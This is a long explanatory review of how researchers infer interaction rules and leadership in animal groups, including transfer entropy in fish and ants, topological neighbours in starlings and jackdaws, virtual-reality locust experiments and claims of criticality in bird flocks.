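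The history length k is one of the most important choices in analyzing real tracks. Two fish might ignore each other but both turn in the rhythm left, left, right, right, with X one step behind Y. With k = 1, Y's last turn doesn't predict its next one, but X's last turn does. The transfer entropy from X to Y is therefore 1 bit, even though the fish don't interact and X lags behind Y. With k = 2, Y's own past is enough to predict its next turn, and the transfer entropy falls to 0. A longer history makes this error less likely but needs much more data, because the number of possible histories doubles with each added turn.

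The delay between X's move and Y's response also matters, because researchers can miss the response if they look for it too early or too late. They sometimes try several delays and keep the one that gives the highest transfer entropy. That delay may match the animals' reaction time, but picking the highest value also favours chance peaks.

Headings vary continuously, so researchers must estimate the probabilities. They can sort headings into bins or use the KSG estimator, which approximates the density of the data from the distance between each point and its nearest neighbours. KSG estimates are sometimes slightly negative, even though true transfer entropy cannot be negative.

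Finally, researchers compare the result with surrogate data, in which they have broken any link between the animals. One method is to shuffle X's moves, but this would not expose the mistake in the rhythm example, because it destroys X's rhythm as well as its timing relative to Y. Another is to pair Y with an X from a different trial, which preserves both rhythms. Half of the possible shifts between the two rhythms would again give 1 bit, which would warn researchers that the original result can arise without interaction.

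### Speed, species and stopping

Kent, Lukeman and colleagues (2019), in *Speed-mediated properties of schooling*, filmed groups of five rainbowfish in a ring-shaped tank, using five species in all. They measured transfer entropy with the KSG estimator, a history of three steps, a delay of 100 milliseconds and shuffled surrogates. Transfer entropy was roughly 0.01 to 0.03 bits higher when the fish swam fast than when they swam slowly. It was also higher when they were well aligned. Speed accounted for about 19% of the variation in transfer entropy, and alignment for about 35%.

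These two results overlap, because faster fish were also better aligned. Faster fish swam more in single file too, so one fish might pass an irregularity in the wall shortly after another and make the same adjustment. Kent and colleagues' measurements show only that a fish's heading became easier to predict from its neighbours' headings, though they suggest that fast, aligned schools benefit from the extra flow of information.

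In *Cohesion, order and information flow in the collective motion of mixed-species shoals*, Ward, Schaerf and colleagues (2018) used nearly the same settings to compare shoals of six fish. Some shoals contained one species, and others mixed three threespine sticklebacks with three ninespine sticklebacks or three roach. In all 30 trials, transfer entropy was higher than in any of 1,000 surrogates. Single-species shoals were better aligned, but average transfer entropy was not significantly lower in the mixed shoals.

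In shoals of threespine sticklebacks and roach, the sticklebacks tended to swim nearer the front and their movements better predicted those of other fish, as most people would expect of leaders. In shoals of threespine and ninespine sticklebacks, the ninespines were the better predictors, even though the two species did not differ significantly in position. Recording only which fish swam in front would have missed this. But with only six shoals of each type, the test could have missed a real difference in position.

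Which animal seems to lead also depends on which behaviour the researchers record. Valentini, Mizumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the structure of information flows discriminates similar animal social behaviors*, analysed 20 tandem runs in which one *Temnothorax* ant led another to a new nest. When they reduced each track to clockwise and anticlockwise turns, the transfer entropy from leader to follower was 0.149 bits, compared with 0.037 bits in surrogates that paired ants from different runs. From follower to leader, it was no higher than in the surrogates.

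They then reduced the same tracks to pauses and movements, and the direction of prediction reversed. The followers' movements predicted the leaders' pauses, with a transfer entropy of 0.042 bits, compared with 0.008 in the surrogates. This is probably because the follower has to learn the route. It breaks contact to search nearby, and the leader waits until the follower touches it again. So although the leader sets the direction, the pair moves at the follower's pace. In two termite species, whose pairs use tandem runs to stay together while they look for a home, the leader's movements predicted both the follower's turns and its pauses.

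The calculation in the ant study also needs a lot of data. For turns, it used a history of nine steps, which allows 512 histories. Including the leader's turn and the follower's next turn gives 2,048 combinations, with about 12,000 observations to cover them, or an average of about six each. Chance matches in such thin data probably explain why unrelated ants still had 0.037 bits. The researchers also tried 900 settings for each species and kept those with the largest difference between the two directions. This probably exaggerates the difference, though they report that the pattern was robust across settings.

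### The runners and the hidden cue

Daftari, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information*, a study of golden shiners, warn against inferring too much from such patterns. They compare animal groups to runners in a race, who seem to follow the one in front although each is heading for the finish line independently.

A hidden cue can produce the same illusion in transfer entropy. Suppose a light flashes at random on the left or the right at every step. X turns towards the flash after one step, and Y turns towards it after two. Y's turn always matches X's previous turn, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, as it was when Y copied X. But X has no influence on Y, which would make the same turns if X were not there. The two cases produce identical tracks, so we can't tell them apart from the tracks alone. The logs of two AI agents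 could be misleading in the same way if the agents read the same news at different times.

Transfer entropy from one process to another can be above zero even when the first does not directly influence the second. The hidden light is one example. Daftari and colleagues, who include Pilkiewicz, give another, in which two animals that follow the same leader can have transfer entropy between them without influencing each other. Both examples contradict *Decoding collective communications using information theory tools* (Pilkiewicz, Lemasson and colleagues, 2020), which states that transfer entropy is above zero only when one process directly influences the other.

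If researchers can record the hidden cue, they can condition on it by including it in both predictions. The light two steps earlier fully predicts Y's turn, so X's turn adds nothing and the transfer entropy drops to 0. Causation entropy conditions on the rest of the group in the same way. It measures how much X's past adds to a prediction of Y's next move that already uses the pasts of Y and every other member. Pilkiewicz and colleagues illustrate it with simulated ants in single file, each of which imperfectly copies the steps of the ant ahead. Transfer entropy to an ant is above zero from several of the ants ahead of it, but causation entropy is 0.5 bits from the ant directly ahead and zero from all the others.

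Conditioning can also hide real influence. Pilkiewicz and colleagues simulated 50 agents that aligned with their neighbours. Causation entropy between pairs was mostly close to zero, even when every agent responded to every other, because each agent's heading added little information beyond the other headings. Conditioning on more animals also requires more data. If each turn is either left or right, adding one past turn from each of eight more animals multiplies the number of possible combinations by 256.

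Daftari and colleagues propose a less demanding test. They calculate the mutual information between one animal's position now and the other's position at a range of earlier times. If one follows the other, the mutual information should peak at a delay equal to the follower's reaction time. If each moves independently at its own steady pace, like the runners, it should stay roughly flat. They filmed pairs of golden shiners in a ring-shaped tank and found a peak at about 0.53 seconds in one half-hour recording. They chose that recording because one fish nearly always seemed to be following the other, so the result tests the method but is little evidence of how often shiners follow one another.

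This test would not expose the hidden light, which produces a sharp peak at a delay of one step. It could also fail for runners. If they slow down one after another at the same hill, their positions may be most closely related at a delay. Daftari and colleagues accept that a peak is consistent with following but does not prove it.

### When the leader changes

An average over a whole recording can hide a change of leader. If X leads for the first half and Y for the second, the transfer entropies in the two directions may cancel out. Mwaffo, Keshavan and colleagues (*Detecting intermittent switching leadership in coupled dynamical systems*, 2018) therefore divide a recording into short windows. For each window, they subtract the transfer entropy from Y to X from the transfer entropy from X to Y, and add the difference to a running total. If the difference is 0.1 bits for five windows and −0.1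 bits for the next five, the total rises to 0.5 bits and then returns to 0. The turning point marks the change of leader.

The windows have to be short enough to catch each change but long enough to contain sufficient data. The golden shiners swapped places 15 times in half an hour, or about once every two minutes. Two minutes of video at 40 frames per second contains 4,800 frames, but consecutive frames are nearly identical. If independent observations have to be 2.5 seconds apart, as in Daftari and colleagues' model of the fish, two minutes provides only 48. Pilkiewicz and colleagues found that 50 simulated trajectories were too few to reliably show even how mutual information changed over time.

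### Animals that know something the others do not

Leaders can also be identified from what each animal knows. In *Quantifying individual influence in leading-following behavior of Bechstein's bats*, Mavrodiev, Fleischmann and colleagues (2021) studied two colonies in Germany whose females change roosts almost daily. Each summer they put up new roost boxes with readers that recorded every tagged bat at the entrance. A bat counted as naive about a box until its first recorded visit, and as experienced afterwards. If a naive and an experienced bat arrived at a box within five minutes of each other, the researchers counted the experienced bat as having led the other there.

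The readers give a fairly reliable record of which bats had visited a box, though a bat might have found one without going in. They are weaker evidence that one bat followed another. The experienced bat is defined as the leader even if the naive one enters first, so the counts can't be used to test whether bats prefer to follow experienced companions. The count also depends on the cut-off time, because bats swarm around their new roost before dawn and may arrive together by chance. For one colony in one summer, the researchers counted 321 events up to 5 a.m. and 201 up to 2 a.m. They chose 5 a.m. because the gaps between arrivals changed significantly only when later hours were included.

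An informed animal may not be the first to move. Valentini, Pavlic and colleagues found in *Naïve individuals promote collective exploration in homing pigeons* that when a naive bird was paired with one that knew a way home, the naive bird started most of the detours on their first flight together.

An experiment can separate these meanings by choosing at random which animals receive the information. Researchers might train some fish to expect food on the left, then put each one in a group of untrained fish. If these groups go left more often than groups without a trained fish, the training caused the difference, rather than a hidden cue in the tank. The training may also have made the fish bolder or faster, so each comparison group should include a fish that was trained for just as long but learned nothing about where the food is. A robot gives the experimenter even more control, because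 its movements need not depend on the cues that guide the animals around it.

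## Which neighbours does an animal respond to?

A starling in a large flock probably keeps track of only a small fraction of the birds around it. It might respond to every bird within a fixed distance (a metric neighbourhood), to a fixed number of nearest birds however far away they are (a topological neighbourhood), or to the birds it can see (a visual neighbourhood). It might copy its neighbours' direction, move towards them or avoid them. Transfer entropy between pairs of birds is little help in distinguishing these possibilities, because it also picks up indirect influence.

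### Starlings above Rome

Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues measured the positions of starlings flocking at dusk over a roost by Rome's Termini railway station (*Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance*, 2007). They set cameras 25 m apart on a nearby terrace and photographed each flock ten times a second for up to eight seconds.

A near bird shifts more between the two views than a distant one. If the cameras point in parallel, a bird at distance z shifts by

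s = fd/z

Here d is the distance between the cameras and f is their focal length, 4,335 pixels. A bird 100 m away shifts by 1,084 pixels and a bird 101 m away by 1,073, so an error of one pixel misplaces a bird at that distance by about 9 cm.

The hard part is matching each bird between two photographs when a flock appears as a thousand similar dots. *The STARFLAG handbook on collective animal behaviour* (2008), which sets out the project's methods, describes solving this problem as the key to its results. The team placed a third camera 2.5 m from one of the others. The views from these two were so alike that software could match about 90% of the birds between them, compared with about 20% between the distant pair. The matches from both pairs determined the geometry of the three cameras, which the software used to carry the remaining matches over to the distant pair. It matched 88% of the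 birds on average, and in tests on simulated flocks fewer than 5% of its matches were wrong.

The team recorded about 500 flocking events, of which around 50 were usable, and analysed ten, with flocks of 448 to 2,631 birds. They chose compact flocks with sharp edges and left out those too dense for the software, so their results may not hold for very loose or very tight flocks.

Positions alone do not show a bird responding to anything. However, a starling's nearest neighbour was rarely directly ahead of it or behind it, while its tenth-nearest could be in any direction. Ballerini and colleagues reasoned that interactions between birds cause this gap, so the neighbour at which the gap disappears marks the limit of interaction. They measured the gap for the nth-nearest neighbour with

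γ(n) = (W · V)²

V and W are arrows of length 1. V points in the flock's direction of travel, and W lies along the line where nth-nearest neighbours are scarcest. γ is the square of W's component along V, so it is 1 when W lies along the direction of travel. If the neighbours are scattered at random, W is equally likely to point in any direction, and γ averages 1/3 because the squares of W's three components add up to 1 and are equal on average. In the real flocks, γ fell to 1/3 at the sixth or seventh neighbour on average.

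Any such number of birds also corresponds to a distance in metres, so the team had to compare flocks with different spacing. If r₁ is the average distance to the nearest bird, the number of birds within a distance r is proportional to (r/r₁)³. Doubling the spacing spreads the same birds over eight times the volume. A bird that responds to everything within a fixed radius then loses seven-eighths of its neighbours, while a bird that responds to a fixed number loses none. In the densest flock, the sixth-nearest bird was 1.25 m away on average, which gives these approximate figures:

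| Average distance to the nearest bird | Birds within 1.25 m | Distance to the sixth-nearest bird |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 m (densest flock) | 6 | 1.25 m |
| 1.36 m (double the spacing) | 0.75 | 2.5 m |
| 1.51 m (sparsest flock) | 0.5 | 2.8 m |

Across the ten flocks, the distance at which the gap disappeared increased with spacing, and spacing accounted for 78% of the variation in that distance. The number of neighbours at which the gap disappeared had no detectable relationship with spacing.

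This evidence that starlings respond to a fixed number of neighbours is indirect, although Ballerini and colleagues call it proof. They acknowledge that responding to a fixed number of neighbours is mathematically equivalent to responding to those within a fixed multiple of the flock's average spacing. They prefer the fixed number partly because it fits laboratory findings that pigeons can tell sets of objects apart by number only up to about seven. They also studied how the birds were arranged, not how one bird's movement affected another's, so their method would miss any response that doesn't affect the arrangement.

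Their simulations suggest why responding to a fixed number of neighbours might be useful. When a predator attacked a simulated flock of 200 birds that responded to all neighbours within a fixed distance, the flock most often broke into five pieces. Flocks whose birds responded to a fixed number of neighbours most often stayed whole, because a bird pushed away from the others still responded to its nearest neighbours.

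### Jackdaws on the way to roost and around a fox

Even if starlings do respond to a fixed number of neighbours, a species may not always follow the same rule. For *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks*, Ling, McIvor and colleagues (2019) filmed wild jackdaws in Cornwall with four synchronised cameras. In winter they recorded six flocks of 25 to 330 birds on their way to roost. In the breeding season they recorded ten mobbing flocks of 4 to 120 birds, which form when jackdaws gather to drive off a predator. They attracted these flocks by uncovering a stuffed fox with a flapping model bird in its mouth and playing jackdaws' scolding calls.

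Within a flock, a neighbour's distance and its rank (nearest, second-nearest and so on) increase together, so their effects are easy to confuse. Ling and colleagues separated them by holding one constant. For example, they could compare third-nearest neighbours 2 m away with third-nearest neighbours 4 m away. The interaction should weaken with distance if jackdaws respond to neighbours within a fixed radius, but not if they respond to a fixed number of neighbours.

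In mobbing flocks, interactions depended on distance. Neighbours' headings differed more the further apart the birds were, whatever their rank, and the uneven arrangement faded at about 5 m. In roosting flocks, headings were similar at every distance and rank, but they are weak evidence of the rule the birds followed because all the birds were going to the same place. The arrangement, which was more informative, depended mainly on rank, and the birds typically interacted with seven or eight neighbours.

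Mobbing flocks also became more ordered as density increased, whereas roosting flocks were almost perfectly ordered at any density. Among 154 groups taken from the mobbing flocks, the order parameter Φ rose roughly as density to the power 0.37, so doubling the density raised Φ by about 29%.

This is good evidence that jackdaws do not always interact in the same way, but the two kinds of flock differed in several respects. The roosting flocks flew in winter towards a shared destination and included mated pairs flying together, whereas the mobbing flocks formed in summer around a fixed object and had no such pairs. Playing scolding calls to winter flocks would help separate the effect of the predator from that of the season. The evidence that roosting jackdaws respond to a fixed number of neighbours is also weaker than it is for starlings. Ling and colleagues compared only the three largest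 flocks across densities, and the results for those flocks matched closely only for the first few neighbours.

### Turning and speed in fish

The arrangement of a flock does not show what a bird does when a neighbour moves. Two studies from 2011 addressed this more directly in fish by measuring how each fish changed its speed and direction when a neighbour was in a particular place. The resulting charts are known as force maps, though the "force" is just the fish's average acceleration:

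F(x, y) = average acceleration when the neighbour is at (x, y)

The position (x, y) is relative to the fish's own position and heading. Researchers split the acceleration into a forward part, which changes the fish's speed, and a sideways part, which turns it. The map describes the response to the neighbour only if other influences, such as the tank walls, cancel out in the average.

For *Inferring the rules of interaction of shoaling fish* (2011), Herbert-Read, Perna and colleagues filmed mosquitofish in groups of two, four and eight, with 12 five-minute trials for each group size. A fish slowed down when a neighbour was directly ahead within about 6 cm, and sped up when a neighbour was directly behind within that distance. Beyond 6 cm, the response reversed and the fish moved towards its neighbour. Fish also turned towards their neighbours, most strongly towards those at right angles to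 their own heading.

Katz, Tunstrom and colleagues (2011), in *Inferring the structure and dynamics of interactions in schooling fish*, mapped how golden shiners respond to one another in shoals of two and three. They too found that changes of speed were a major part of how fish interact. Many models leave out these changes by assuming that every animal moves at a constant speed.

Neither study found good evidence that fish match their neighbours' headings, even though both species swim in aligned groups. Following a neighbour can produce the same alignment. For example, if fish A swims steadily north, fish B might start 10 cm to the west, swim at the same speed and always point straight at A. B first heads due east, at right angles to A. As A moves on, B gradually turns north and ends up 5 cm behind A on the same heading. (The distance between the fish plus A's northward lead over B is always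 10 cm, and in the end the two are equal.) B never uses A's heading, but anyone who measured only headings would see B come into line with A.

The mosquitofish data fit this explanation. A fish's direction best matched the direction that the fish in front had taken about a second earlier.

Alignment is also hard to detect because neighbours in a school nearly always head the same way, so the data contain few moments when a fish's heading differs much from its neighbours'. Mudaliar and Schaerf (2023), in *An examination of force maps targeted at orientation interactions in moving groups*, tested force maps on simulated animals whose rules they knew. Simple maps could reveal an alignment rule but exaggerated the distance over which it worked. Neighbours also aligned strongly in simulations with no alignment rule.

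Some animals probably do align with their neighbours. *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions* (2014) reports that pigeons, unlike the fish in the 2011 studies, showed strong and explicit alignment. The pigeons kept a fairly constant speed and avoided collisions mainly by turning.

The mosquitofish also show that correlations can overstate how many neighbours an animal responds to. A fish's turns were as closely correlated with the movements of its second- and third-nearest neighbours as with those of its nearest. But when Herbert-Read and colleagues fitted a model that predicted each fish's movement from its own recent behaviour, the nearest wall and its three nearest neighbours together, the nearest neighbour had much the largest effect of the three. At 15 cm directly ahead, it produced five times as much acceleration as the second-nearest neighbour in the same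 position. The correlations with the other two probably arose because the fish influenced one another in turn.

The range found in starlings might be too long for a similar reason. Even if each bird positions itself only around its closest neighbours, those neighbours position themselves around their own, which could create a pattern that extends several birds away. Herbert-Read and colleagues suggest applying their fitting method to birds to see whether birds also respond to fewer neighbours than their arrangement implies.

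Katz and colleagues found that a golden shiner's response to two neighbours was not simply the average of its responses to each one separately. Even a complete description of how one fish responds to another would therefore miss part of what happens in a group of three.

### Responding only to faster fish

Force maps also average over neighbours that a fish may treat differently. In *Selective social interactions and speed-induced leadership in schooling fish*, Puy, Gimeno and colleagues (2024) filmed 39 black neon tetras and mapped each fish's acceleration against the difference between its velocity and that of its nearest neighbour. A fish adjusted its velocity towards that of a faster neighbour, but seemed to do the opposite when the neighbour was slower, actively avoiding alignment.

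The researchers first built a model in which fish did this. It reproduced the map, but some of the simulated fish kept accelerating and rushed to the front of the school, unlike the real fish. In their second model, each fish responds only to faster neighbours. This also reproduced the map, and the fish moved more realistically. A fish that ignores its slow nearest neighbour may be heading towards a faster fish further away, so it appears to be avoiding the nearest one.

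The rule in the second model is non-reciprocal, so one fish can influence another without being influenced in return. Leadership depends on current speed and can pass from fish to fish. This makes selective attention a plausible explanation of the apparent anti-alignment, but Puy and colleagues compared only a few possible rules, and others might fit as well.

### Locusts in a virtual swarm

Juvenile desert locusts, which cannot yet fly, march across the ground in bands. For years they were a leading example of the Vicsek model, published in 1995, in which every animal moves at the same speed and repeatedly updates its direction:

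new heading = average heading of neighbours within distance r + random error

At low density, an animal has few neighbours to average and the group is disordered. As density rises, the errors cancel better and the group starts to move together. In 2006, a team that included Iain Couzin reported this change in locusts marching around a ring-shaped arena. But dense groups also tend to be well ordered, so a locust in one sees both more neighbours and more consistent movement, and either could make it march in line. The same uncertainty applies to the mobbing jackdaws, whose groups were also more ordered when they were denser.

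In *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts*, Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues (2025) first tested which senses locusts need to march with a band, in the field during a 2020 outbreak in Kenya. They put marked locusts back into marching bands after removing the antennae of 89, covering the parts of the eyes that detect polarised light in 54, and completely blinding 114. Another 110 were controls with all their senses intact. The controls, the locusts without antennae and those with partly covered eyes marched with the band, but the blinded locusts moved in random directions, even when others bumped into them. Locusts therefore need vision to march in the band's direction, but the field test does not show that vision is enough on its own, because the sighted locusts could still feel their neighbours.

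In the laboratory, the researchers put single locusts into virtual bands. Each locust walked freely on a device that kept it in place while projectors surrounded it with moving three-dimensional images of other locusts. The images could not touch it or give off a smell, so any social response had to rely on sight.

Sayin and colleagues varied the density of the virtual band from 1 to 64 locusts per square metre and, independently, its order from 0 to 1. Over 421 trials, real locusts aligned more closely with more orderly bands, while density had no significant effect. They also reanalysed the data from the 2006 study and found that the supposed change with density disappeared once they allowed for statistical effects of group size.

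Many animals turn with a large moving pattern, such as a passing swarm. This reflex, called the optomotor response, is not enough to make a locust march. Locusts reared alone turned with moving dots at least as readily as locusts reared in groups, but only those reared in groups marched with a virtual band.

Pursuit seemed a better explanation. Locusts placed just behind a virtual band marched after it, and even a single virtual locust could lead them. In an arena with 2,000 real locusts, each locust also tended to follow those close in front of it.

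One experiment placed a locust midway between two virtual bands, one on each side, both marching in the same direction. The bands were either 8 or 50 cm away. In the usual models that combine attraction with alignment, the equal attractions to left and right cancel out, so the locust should march along with both bands. But the 50 locusts tested mostly headed straight towards one band or the other, at right angles to the march. This also counts against the optomotor response as an explanation, because it would have carried them along with the bands.

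Each virtual locust in this test appeared for only a tenth of a second, so that the real locust couldn't chase a particular individual. A locust that needed longer than that to judge its neighbours' direction might fail to align for that reason alone. Attraction could also mask a weak tendency to align once the locust drifted slightly towards one side. So the test is strong evidence that attraction dominates, but weaker evidence that locusts never align.

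### A decision instead of an average

Sayin and colleagues propose that a locust chooses between directions using a network called a ring attractor. In their model, neurons form a ring, and each position on the ring represents a direction around the locust. Seeing a neighbour excites the neurons for that neighbour's direction. Active neurons excite others close to them on the ring and inhibit those further away until one peak of activity remains, and the locust walks in the corresponding direction. The network uses only where the neighbours are, not where they are heading.

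Unlike simple alignment, the model predicts that a locust will walk between two neighbours that lie in similar directions, because their peaks merge. If the directions are far enough apart, the peaks compete and the locust should follow only one neighbour. In a test with two virtual locusts marching side by side, real locusts followed a path between them when the virtual locusts were close together and chose one when they were further apart. Baboons switch from compromise to choice in a similar way, but this does not show that their brains use the same mechanism.

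Some physicists think the Vicsek model was never meant to pass such tests. In Wright's *Desert Locusts Follow Unexpected Motion Rules* (2025), Alexandre Solon of Sorbonne University says the model describes universal properties of collective motion and is not meant to predict how one locust responds to complex stimuli. A model can describe a group's large-scale behaviour without describing its members' rules, but the locust results weaken this defence because the model's large-scale predictions included a change from disorder to order as density rises.

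The ring attractor has a related problem. Simulated groups that use it form highly ordered swarms, so locusts could march together without copying each other's headings. But groups that follow alignment rules also become ordered, so the simulations can't establish which mechanism locusts use. The experiments with two bands and two virtual locusts provide better evidence because the competing rules predict different movements in them.

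Virtual reality makes such experiments possible. In a real group, an animal influences the neighbours it is responding to. Couzin says in the Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms* (2025) that this is part of why the rules are so hard to infer. Virtual neighbours can ignore the real animal, so its movements cannot be the cause of theirs. Experimenters can also create combinations that are rare in nature, such as a sparse band in perfect order. But a virtual band that never reacts cannot show how real locusts adjust to one another. The evidence for the ring attractor also comes only from how locusts move, because nobody has yet identified the neural circuits they use to pursue their neighbours.

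## Are starling flocks and midge swarms near a critical point?

A starling that responds only to its six or seven nearest neighbours can still turn in step with birds on the far side of the flock, because those neighbours respond to neighbours of their own. Influence that passes from bird to bird should normally fade with distance, but in starling flocks, changes in direction and speed are correlated across the whole flock, even when it is very large. Some physicists think this happens because flocks are near a critical point, like a magnet at the temperature where it loses its magnetism. They have made a similar claim about midge swarms.

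### What happens in a magnet

Each atom in a magnet acts like a small arrow that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat jostles it out of line. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity that moves the magnet from one collective state to another. Most of the arrows point the same way below a critical temperature, T_c, but above it they point in all directions and the magnetism disappears.

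Even just above T_c, atoms form patches that point roughly the same way. The correlation length ξ is the typical size of these patches. In an infinitely large magnet, the patches grow without limit as the temperature T approaches T_c:

ξ ∝ |T − T_c|^(−ν)

The susceptibility χ, which measures how strongly the magnet responds to a weak magnetic field, grows in the same way but with a different exponent, γ. To see why it grows, suppose that N atoms turn in blocks of m, and each block points up or down at random. A weak field pulls on a block m times as hard as on a single atom, so the response per atom is m times as large. The blocks also make the magnet fluctuate more when there is no field. The total of N/m blocks, each contributing +m or −m, has variance Nm, compared with N for independent atoms. Because the response and the variance grow by the same factor, researchers can estimate susceptibility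 from spontaneous fluctuations, without disturbing the system.

In a magnet of length L, the patches cannot outgrow the magnet, so the susceptibility reaches a peak instead of becoming infinite. The peak comes roughly where ξ would reach L. Its distance from T_c is therefore proportional to L^(−1/ν), and its height to L^(γ/ν). These relations are called finite-size scaling. Biologists can test for similar scaling by measuring flocks of different sizes and checking whether correlations lengthen with the flock, since data from a single flock can establish only that correlations are long.

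### Why the correlation has to cross zero

If bird i has velocity vᵢ and the flock's average velocity is V, the bird's fluctuation is uᵢ = vᵢ − V. The correlation function is

C(r) = average of uᵢ · uⱼ over all pairs of birds a distance r apart

C(r) is positive if birds at that distance tend to deviate from the average in the same way, and negative if they deviate in opposite ways. Because the fluctuations of all the birds add up to zero,

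0 = |Σ uᵢ|² = Σ |uᵢ|² + Σ uᵢ · uⱼ (over all i ≠ j)

The first sum on the right is positive, so the second must be negative. If nearby birds agree, birds further apart must disagree, and C(r) must cross zero somewhere in between. For example, if four birds fly in a row, 1 m apart, with sideways fluctuations of +1, +1, −1 and −1, C(r) is 1/3 at 1 m and −1 at 2 m and 3 m.

A crossing therefore appears in any finite group whose nearby members agree, whether or not the group is near a critical point. The evidence for criticality is how the crossing point, r₀, changes with the group's length, L. If correlations fade over a fixed distance, r₀ grows with the logarithm of L, so each doubling of the flock's length adds the same number of metres to r₀. If correlations are scale-free, meaning they have no characteristic length, doubling the flock's length doubles r₀.

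### Direction and speed in starling flocks

Cavagna, Cimarelli and colleagues (2009), in *Scale-free correlations in bird flocks*, calculated r₀ for 24 starling flocks above Rome, using the three-dimensional reconstructions described earlier. The flocks contained between 122 and 4,268 birds and were between 9.1 and 85.7 m long. The crossing point grew in proportion to length:

r₀ = 0.35L for direction, and r₀ = 0.36L for speed

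Direction correlations would cross zero between birds 7 m apart in a flock 20 m long, and between birds 28 m apart in a flock 80 m long. The correlations also weakened very little as flocks grew. Two birds 1 m apart in a 10 m flock would be about as strongly correlated as two birds 10 m apart in a 100 m flock.

To check how well their method could detect shorter correlations, the researchers kept the birds' positions but replaced their fluctuations with random ones whose correlation faded over a chosen distance. When this distance was much shorter than the flock, the fluctuations formed many small patches, unlike the two large patches in the real flocks. When it was longer than the flock, the artificial data were barely distinguishable from the real data. The measurements are good evidence that correlations span the flock, but they can't distinguish a correlation length of several hundred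 metres from an infinite one.

*Density-Independent Model of Self-Propelled Particles* (2013) similarly objects that a large but finite correlation length can look scale-free over a small range of sizes, especially when the sample contains few flocks and some may differ more in density than in number. Later recordings extended the range down to flocks of 10 birds, and the correlation length of speed still grew in proportion to flock length. This makes a short correlation length less plausible, but no limited range of sizes can rule out a very long but finite one.

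### Why direction is weaker evidence than speed

Long-range correlations in direction do not require a critical point. Above the roost, no compass direction is better than another, so a flock that settles on one breaks what physicists call a rotational symmetry. This makes gentle bends in the flock very hard to remove. Suppose the birds' headings change steadily by 10° from one end of a row to the other. Neighbours differ by about 1° in a row of 10 birds, but by only 0.1° in a row of 100. Birds that correct their headings only by comparing them with their neighbours' will do very little to straighten the longer row. Bends can therefore span a flock of any size. *Flocking at the edge of chaos* (2015) notes that models produce scale-free correlations even when the group is highly ordered.

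This explanation does not work for speed, because a starling has a comfortable speed set by its body and the mechanics of flight. A bird flying 1 m per second too fast is still too fast when all its neighbours do the same, so it should slow down again, and speed correlations should fade over a fixed distance. *Colloquium* (2017), a review of criticality in living systems, therefore allows that broken symmetry might explain the direction result but interprets the speed result as a sign that flocks may be tuned to a critical point.

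Flocks with a destination could help test this reasoning. Jackdaws flying to their roost do not choose freely among directions, so the symmetry argument does not predict long-range direction correlations for them.

### Predicting the whole flock from neighbours

The original starling study could not establish why speeds were correlated over such long distances. Physicists from the same collaboration addressed this with the maximum-entropy method, which takes a few measured averages and selects the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that reproduce them. This adds no structure that the averages do not require. For a die known only to have six faces, the method gives each face a probability of 1/6.

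The researchers first modelled only the birds' flight directions, in *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds* (2011). They fitted the model to one average, the similarity between a bird's direction and those of its nearest neighbours, and it predicted direction correlations across the whole flock. The model is equivalent to the Heisenberg model, a standard description of a magnet whose atoms interact only with nearby atoms (*Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, 2024).

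Bialek, Cavagna and colleagues (2014), in *Social interactions dominate speed control in poising natural flocks near criticality*, added speed. They fitted three averages: the difference between a bird's velocity and those of its nearest neighbours, the mean speed, and the variance of speed. The distribution with the highest entropy is then

P ∝ exp[−(J/4V²) Σ nᵢⱼ |vᵢ − vⱼ|² − (g/2V²) Σ (sᵢ − V)²]

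Here sᵢ is the speed of bird i and V is now the flock's mean speed. nᵢⱼ is 1 if birds i and j are each among the other's n nearest neighbours, ½ if only one is, and 0 otherwise. J measures how strongly birds match their neighbours, and g how strongly each bird keeps to the mean speed. The researchers adjusted J and g until the model reproduced the measured averages, and chose the n that made the observed velocities most probable.

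They did not fit any correlation between distant birds, so they could use these correlations to test the model. In a large flock, the model predicts that speed correlations fade over a distance of about

ξ ≈ d√(Jn/g)

where d is the distance to a neighbouring bird. In the model, the critical point is at g = 0, where ξ becomes infinite. For the real flocks, g/(Jn) was about 0.001, so ξ was about 32 times the distance between neighbours. The predicted correlations in direction and speed matched the data out to distances comparable to the size of the flock. Individual speeds still varied little, by about 7% of the mean in one flock.

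### Can fitting make a flock look critical?

The match is less conclusive than it seems, because a fitted model can look critical even if the birds ignore one another. Suppose birds fly 1 m apart in a row 40 m long, and a wind that strengthens along the row makes their ground speed rise steadily from 11 m per second at one end to 13 at the other. Neighbours then differ by only 0.05 m per second, while speeds across the whole row have a standard deviation of about 0.6. The model can reproduce both figures only if its birds match their neighbours closely and control their own speed weakly, so the fitted value of g is small.

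A steady gradient would also produce correlations that look scale-free. In a long row of evenly spaced birds,

C(r) ∝ (L − r)²/12 − r²/4

which crosses zero at r₀ = L/(1 + √3), or about 0.37L. This is very close to the starling result, although no bird in the example influences another. A flock that stretches as it flies, or turns with its outer birds flying faster, could have a similar gradient.

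Bialek and colleagues answer the general suspicion about fitting by noting that they did not fit the long-range correlations. They also calculate that changing the variance of speed by a factor of two would make the predicted correlations fade much faster than the real ones do. So their method does not make every flock look critical, but a shared gradient could still look like imitation. Comparing flocks of different sizes would be one way to check, because a gradient of fixed steepness would make speeds vary about nine times as much in the longest of the 24 flocks as in the shortest.

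*Colloquium* also discusses recordings of turning flocks, which are better evidence that the birds interact. In these recordings, a change in direction spreads quickly from one bird across the flock, which a steady wind would not explain. However, the recordings concern direction, and the case for criticality is based mainly on speed.

Another problem is that Bialek and colleagues took the velocities of the birds at the edge of the flock from the data and modelled only how order spreads through the interior. Some of the large-scale pattern in the model may therefore come from those measured velocities.

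The model also treats the flock as if it were in equilibrium, although starlings keep moving and changing neighbours. *Short-range interaction vs long-range correlation in bird flocks* (2014) reports that models with and without movement give very similar estimates of the interactions as long as neighbours change places slowly, as they do in natural flocks.

### A better model of speed control

The weak speed control in this model causes problems in both very large and very small flocks. Cavagna, Culla and colleagues (2018) point out in *Low-temperature marginal ferromagnetism explains anomalous scale-free correlations in natural flocks* that g must approach zero for correlations to span ever larger flocks, but then nothing keeps the birds near a reasonable speed.

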